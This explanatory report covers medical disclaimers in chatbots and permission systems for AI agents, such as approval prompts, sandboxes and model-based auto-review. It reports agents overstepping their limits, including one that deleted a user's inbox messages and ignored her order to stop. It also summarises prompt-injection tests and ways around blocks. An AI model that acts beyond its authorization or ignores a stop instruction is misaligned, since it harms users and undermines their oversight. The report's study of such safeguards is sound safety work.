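Small changes in how someone asks can also determine whether a model gives a caution. *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations* found that GPT-4o added a caution to 1.3% of its answers about Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness, with one style of prompt and to around 70% with another. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave disclaimers on all 25 written questions about back pain but on none of the five that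 involved images. Images don't always have this effect, though. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about hip X-rays. Because the rates vary so much, a single percentage is a poor guide to what a particular user will see.

Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. The evidence supports adapting disclaimers more than it supports putting one in every answer, since users could get used to them and the modest benefit that Bo and colleagues found could disappear. A company could instead keep its strongest wording for urgent symptoms, drug interactions and questions that leave out something important, telling the user what is missing in the last case. It might still want a general notice for legal protection, since one helped OpenAI defeat Mark Walters's defamation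 claim.

### What the companies' rules require

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company's models should behave, treats error and harm differently. Its ways of handling possible mistakes include warning users by expressing uncertainty and giving them what they need "to make their own informed decisions". For certain categories of harmful instruction, the rule is "refusal or safe completion". A safe completion gives as much help as the model safely can and leaves out the dangerous part.

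In the February 2025 edition, OpenAI used the phrase "refusal or extra caution" at that point. The newer wording makes it clearer that the alternative to a block is an incomplete answer, not just a more careful one. Users may mistake such an answer for a complete one, as with the partial help in Zheng and colleagues' experiment.

Medical questions often fall between cases where the risk is error and cases where the risk is harm. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a post by the blogger thezvi, lists a rule that again calls for partial help: "Provide information without giving regulated advice". A model following it could explain what a blood-pressure drug does without telling a particular patient to take it. The rule has developer-level authority, so a company that builds a product on the model can change the rule, but an ordinary user can't. A hospital could lift the restriction for its doctors,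 much as a third party can release a blocked order.

OpenAI leaves most decisions about scope to the companies that build on its models. Under its *Model Spec*, models should follow a developer's instructions unless an exception applies, so a bank can use its system prompt to limit an assistant to questions about accounts. The *Model Spec* doesn't tell the bank whether that restriction is wise. When OpenAI announced the February edition, it said that its models should help users "make their own best decisions", but the bank decides how much freedom users of its assistant have.

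Anthropic combines a warning with a requirement for human review. It told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it trains Claude to acknowledge its limits when people ask medical questions. Its usage policy classifies diagnosis and patient care as high-risk uses and requires a qualified professional to review any content or decision that AI assisted. On paper, this is stricter than a disclaimer because it puts a professional between the model and the patient. But the company's statement does not mention any software check that the review has happened. Without one, the requirement depends on people following a written policy, as Tesla's restriction to highways did. Someone asking about a rash at home is also unlikely to have a doctor available to review the answer.

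These rules are harder to defend when a company offers a product specifically for health. Martin and Peile (2026) argue that the intended use of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, includes diagnosing people from their symptoms and referring them for care. They want the FDA to treat it as a medical device and intervene. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, an earlier version of their study, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) note that decision support intended for patients counts as a device whatever it tells them. If regulators accept Martin and Peile's argument, OpenAI could no longer determine the product's intended use just by stating that it is not for diagnosis, and would have to show that the service is safe for the questions patients ask.

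## Agents: asking permission or enforcing boundaries

A user can ignore a chatbot's answer to a question it should have declined, but an AI agent carries out tasks itself. It may edit files, run commands, send messages or spend money, and the user may learn of a mistake only afterwards. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text for the model to follow, and nothing else enforced it.

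When an agent acts for a user, a limit can restrict the agent, the user or both. For example, if Claude Code refuses to overwrite a project's shared history, the programmer can still run the same command, so the limit is enforced on the agent but not on the programmer. An employer can also stop staff from switching the limit off. This restricts what they can delegate to the agent, though they may still be able to do the task themselves.

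### Approval prompts

In the simplest design, the agent asks the user's permission before each action that could change something. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that Claude Code was read-only by default and needed approval to modify anything or run most commands. This is good in principle, because the user knows best what they asked for.

Permission prompts are frequent and hard to read. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents and people's files, and weak user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had approved everything in advance, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not what it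 would do to the files. Some reports involved both problems.

Approval fatigue happens when people get so used to approval prompts that they pay less attention to them. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 people who used agents about their habits. Only 3 said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. The sample is very small, but Claude Code's usage data are consistent with these answers. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of prompts, and put the figure at 97% in August.

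A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, since most commands are harmless and approving them is correct. As further evidence, Anthropic offers the comparison that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. They clearly read some of what they are asked to approve. But rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for changes, so the 39% doesn't show that people would notice a dangerous step.

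For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may only have been tired. They also want tools to record whether a refusal covers one action or a whole approach. For example, a programmer who refuses to let an agent delete a database table probably doesn't want it to empty the table instead.

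### Allow lists and sandboxes

An allow list reduces prompts by naming actions the agent may take without asking. It works well when the entries are narrow, such as one command that runs a project's tests. But people who are tired of prompts tend to write broad entries. Anthropic reported that in June 2026 almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and that many of these rules let the agent run practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. A soft limit that interrupts people too often can therefore protect them less than a milder one they would have kept.

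Fixed rules also can't express much of what people want. Programmers often give an agent a file of written instructions, such as "never commit secrets", which means never saving passwords in a project's history. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) points out that no permission rule can enforce this instruction, because a rule matches the form of a command and doesn't inspect the contents of files. An automated classifier estimated that built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of the security instructions it examined, and human annotators' labels implied a lower figure.

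A sandbox instead restricts what the agent's commands can reach. The operating system enforces these restrictions, so they don't depend on the model following instructions or the user paying attention. The version Anthropic introduced in October 2025 let commands change files only in the current folder and connect only to approved servers, unless the user allowed more. Both restrictions are necessary because an agent that can read private files must not also be able to send them to a stranger.

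Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, is designed around a sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox, which determines what the agent can do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask. By default, commands can write only in the current workspace and have no network access. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval.

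Like most fixed limits, the sandbox can't account for an action's purpose. It blocks a harmless online lookup as firmly as a data leak. Inside the workspace, it can't distinguish a file the user wants to delete from one they need.

### Automated checks

The other 720 actions in OpenAI's sample would each have interrupted someone to ask for approval. In a newer mode called Auto-review, a second agent reviews these requests instead. It approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, the first agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user, so the number of interruptions fell from 720 to 3. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays the same.

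Claude Code's auto mode can run with or without a sandbox. Reading files and making ordinary edits in the project folder need no review, but a second model checks most other actions. By default, auto mode blocks actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage and changes to a live service, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

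OpenAI's reviewer sees the first agent's visible messages and the results of its commands, while Anthropic's sees neither. Anthropic tested a version of its reviewer that saw both, and it did worse on cases of overreach, where an agent does more than the user authorized. Nobody seems to have compared the two companies' designs on the same cases.

Auto mode has two kinds of block, one stronger than the other. A user can clear the weaker one by asking for the exact action. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, a request to "force-push this branch" authorizes Claude to overwrite the branch's shared history, while a general request to clean up does not. The stronger block covers categories of action that auto mode is designed never to approve, whatever the user says. The built-in category is sending private code or secrets outside the organization, and users and employers can add others.

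The weaker block requires the user to name the action and its target, which is more than a "Confirm" button requires. Someone who does this probably knows what they are asking for, though a person in a hurry could still type the words without thinking about the result. The stronger block suits harm that can't be undone, such as the leak of a company secret that someone else has already copied.

### What 1,053 testers approved

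In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest test of approval prompts so far. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do programming work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect, and the vendor recorded each tester's decision. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

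| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers blocked 143 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). If the testers had reviewed only the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, they would have stopped 6, so asking a person as well would have added very little protection in this setting.

The testers also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change. Habituation is the obvious explanation, but people who approve prompts quickly also get through more of them, so careless testers may have made up more of the group that reached 50 prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it allowed for this.

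The 13.6% figure matters because the choice between a block and a warning depends heavily on how many people heed the warning. It should be treated with caution, since Anthropic was testing its own product and benefits when agents can work longer without stopping. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted it, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test could do real damage. Programmers protecting their own work might do better. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and even when the command appeared early, testers missed it about five times in six.

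Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands, so their 13.6% could include some who rejected prompts more or less at random. That would make human review look even weaker. Only a very large correction would close a gap of 75 percentage points on such obviously dangerous commands, but the gap might be much smaller when the danger depends on something only the user knows.

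Anthropic also looked at real use in May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures agree with the experiment but don't add much to it. Users chose their own modes and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The comparison also leaves out unflagged sessions. If the safety systems flag auto mode sessions more readily, perhaps because a blocked action draws attention, more of the flagged auto mode sessions will be harmless and the 2.4% will be too low. Finally, a model did the grading.

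A third set of results concerns prompt injection, an attack that places new instructions for the agent in a web page or file. Trajectory Labs, a company working for Anthropic, made 720 attempts against each of three recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even with no automated check, only 0.09% of attempts against Anthropic's latest models succeeded on average. The models themselves resisted nearly every attack, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that he wanted to see "more independent confirmation" of the results (Willison, 2026).

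### How often the automated check is wrong

The best figures for ordinary work are still from March 2026, when auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach. In some of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had treated the user's approval of one action as permission for a similar one later, the mistake Salerno and colleagues warn about.

Those 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so attentive people had stopped some of the actions that the check would have let through. Anthropic concluded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. This is consistent with its August claim that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure, because that claim concerns typical users, who review less carefully.

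In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independent researchers Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) chose harder cases. They wrote 128 requests with a clear goal but an important detail missing, such as exactly which files the agent should delete, and then judged 253 actions that the agent took.

| Test | What the check should have stopped | Share missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% | 0.4% |
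| Anthropic, August | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not reported |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Invented cases of overreach | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Ji and colleagues, reviewed actions only | Overreach after vague requests | 70.3% | 31.9% |

The figures for Ji and colleagues cover the 160 actions that reached the second model. Auto mode let the other 93 through without that review and missed 81.0% of the overreach overall, so the second model's judgment was only part of the problem. Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because they deliberately chose difficult requests. They also tested auto mode in April, and Anthropic has strengthened it since. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked the check, one round of changes cut the miss rate on invented attacks from 12% to 7%.

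OpenAI's 0.9% is the share of requests that Auto-review refused although a user had approved them, so it measures Auto-review's mistakes only if every user was right to approve. If users approve prompts as carelessly as Anthropic's testers did, Auto-review may have been right to refuse a few of those requests, and wrong to approve some of the others that users had approved.

Vague requests seem to cause more trouble than failures to follow clear ones. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested whether the decisions of eight automated reviewers followed what someone had authorized. Two of them got all 160 cases right. Three others each allowed between 6 and 17 forbidden actions and refused between 8 and 15 permitted ones. A well-chosen reviewer can evidently apply a permission once somebody has stated it. When nobody has, the reviewer has to guess, and asking the user is more useful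 than blocking the action, provided that the question asks for the missing fact. Users can answer "Allow this command?" without thinking more easily than "Which of these two folders should I delete?"

### When the users are not programmers

Most of this research concerns people who can read a command, but Yan studied 113 people without a software background. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. People in the third group first set their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

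The people who saw every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, far more than the testers in Anthropic's study. It probably helped that there were only 18 prompts and that each described the action in plain language. Participants also had more reason to stay alert, because seven of the 18 actions were unwanted, a far higher share than people would normally encounter.

The second group allows a direct comparison between asking and blocking. The model requested the participants' approval for ten actions, including all seven that went too far. Participants approved those seven 46% of the time. Blocking all ten would have stopped every case of overreach, but also three of the 11 actions that the task required. The better choice depends on how bad it is for the assistant to read someone's messages compared with failing to book a taxi.

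People who wrote their own rules got the least protection, blocking only about 40% of the overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the prompt appeared, and then usually approved the action. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had the participant's approval. Yan recruited some of this group later and without random assignment, but the result was similar when those participants were excluded. Yan concludes that "ask" is not a neutral compromise between allowing and forbidding.

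Some of these approvals may have been sensible, and some participants may have changed their minds. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the task but not alarming. But before the simulated day began, Yan had asked participants which kinds of action they would never want. Participants in the third group were later asked to approve 56 unwanted actions of kinds they had ruled out, and they approved 24. All three groups felt about equally in control, so a company can't tell from users' sense of control whether its prompts protect them.

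For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. The agent goes ahead if they do nothing. This would avoid many prompts, but it would protect only people watching the screen.

### What choice the user keeps

Claude Code's limits differ in who can lift them, as *Permission modes* and *Configure auto mode* set out.

| Limit on the agent | What the user can do |
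|---|---|
| Ordinary block in auto mode | Ask for the exact action and target |
| Category that auto mode never approves | Leave auto mode, or run the command personally |
| The user's own rule forbidding an action | Change the rule |
| An employer's rule forbidding an action | Ask the administrator to change it |

The first three limits leave the final decision with the user. The agent declines to help with one action, which the user can still take, so a user who knows how has only a weak complaint about being overruled. Someone who can't write a command has no practical way to run it without the agent, and may not know enough to name the exact action either. As more such people use agents, blocking the agent will often block them too, and they will need an override they can understand.

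The scope of an override also matters. A programmer annoyed by one block can leave auto mode with a single keystroke, but the automated check then stops reviewing all other actions too. Codex has a narrower override that lets the user approve one retry of a refused action, though OpenAI notes that the reviewer may still refuse if its policy doesn't let users authorize that kind of action. If this happens too often, users have a reason to switch to full access, which removes both the sandbox and the prompts.

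Both companies let an employer block these ways around the limits. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company requires its own staff to keep Codex inside the sandbox and doesn't let them give it full access. Its network rules allow expected sites, block some others and require approval for unfamiliar ones. Limits that bind the staff as well as the agent are easier to justify here than on a hobbyist's own computer, because a leak or a deleted database would harm the company and its customers, who did not choose the risk.

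People outside such organizations depend more on the mode a product starts in. Interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now default to auto mode on every plan, except in organizations using Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law, where they start with manual approval. Anthropic still advises people to review important changes to live systems themselves. OpenAI's *Permission modes* recommends starting most tasks in the mode that asks the user. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because Codex asks only when an action would leave the sandbox.

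A user who takes that advice needs to know what they are reviewing. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems, compared them with five commercial agents, and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control. In most Claude Code sessions, for example, the reason given for a block is a fixed label that doesn't explain what is wrong with the particular command. The agent can often find another route with only that label, but a person deciding whether to override the block needs to know what the command would delete, send or change.
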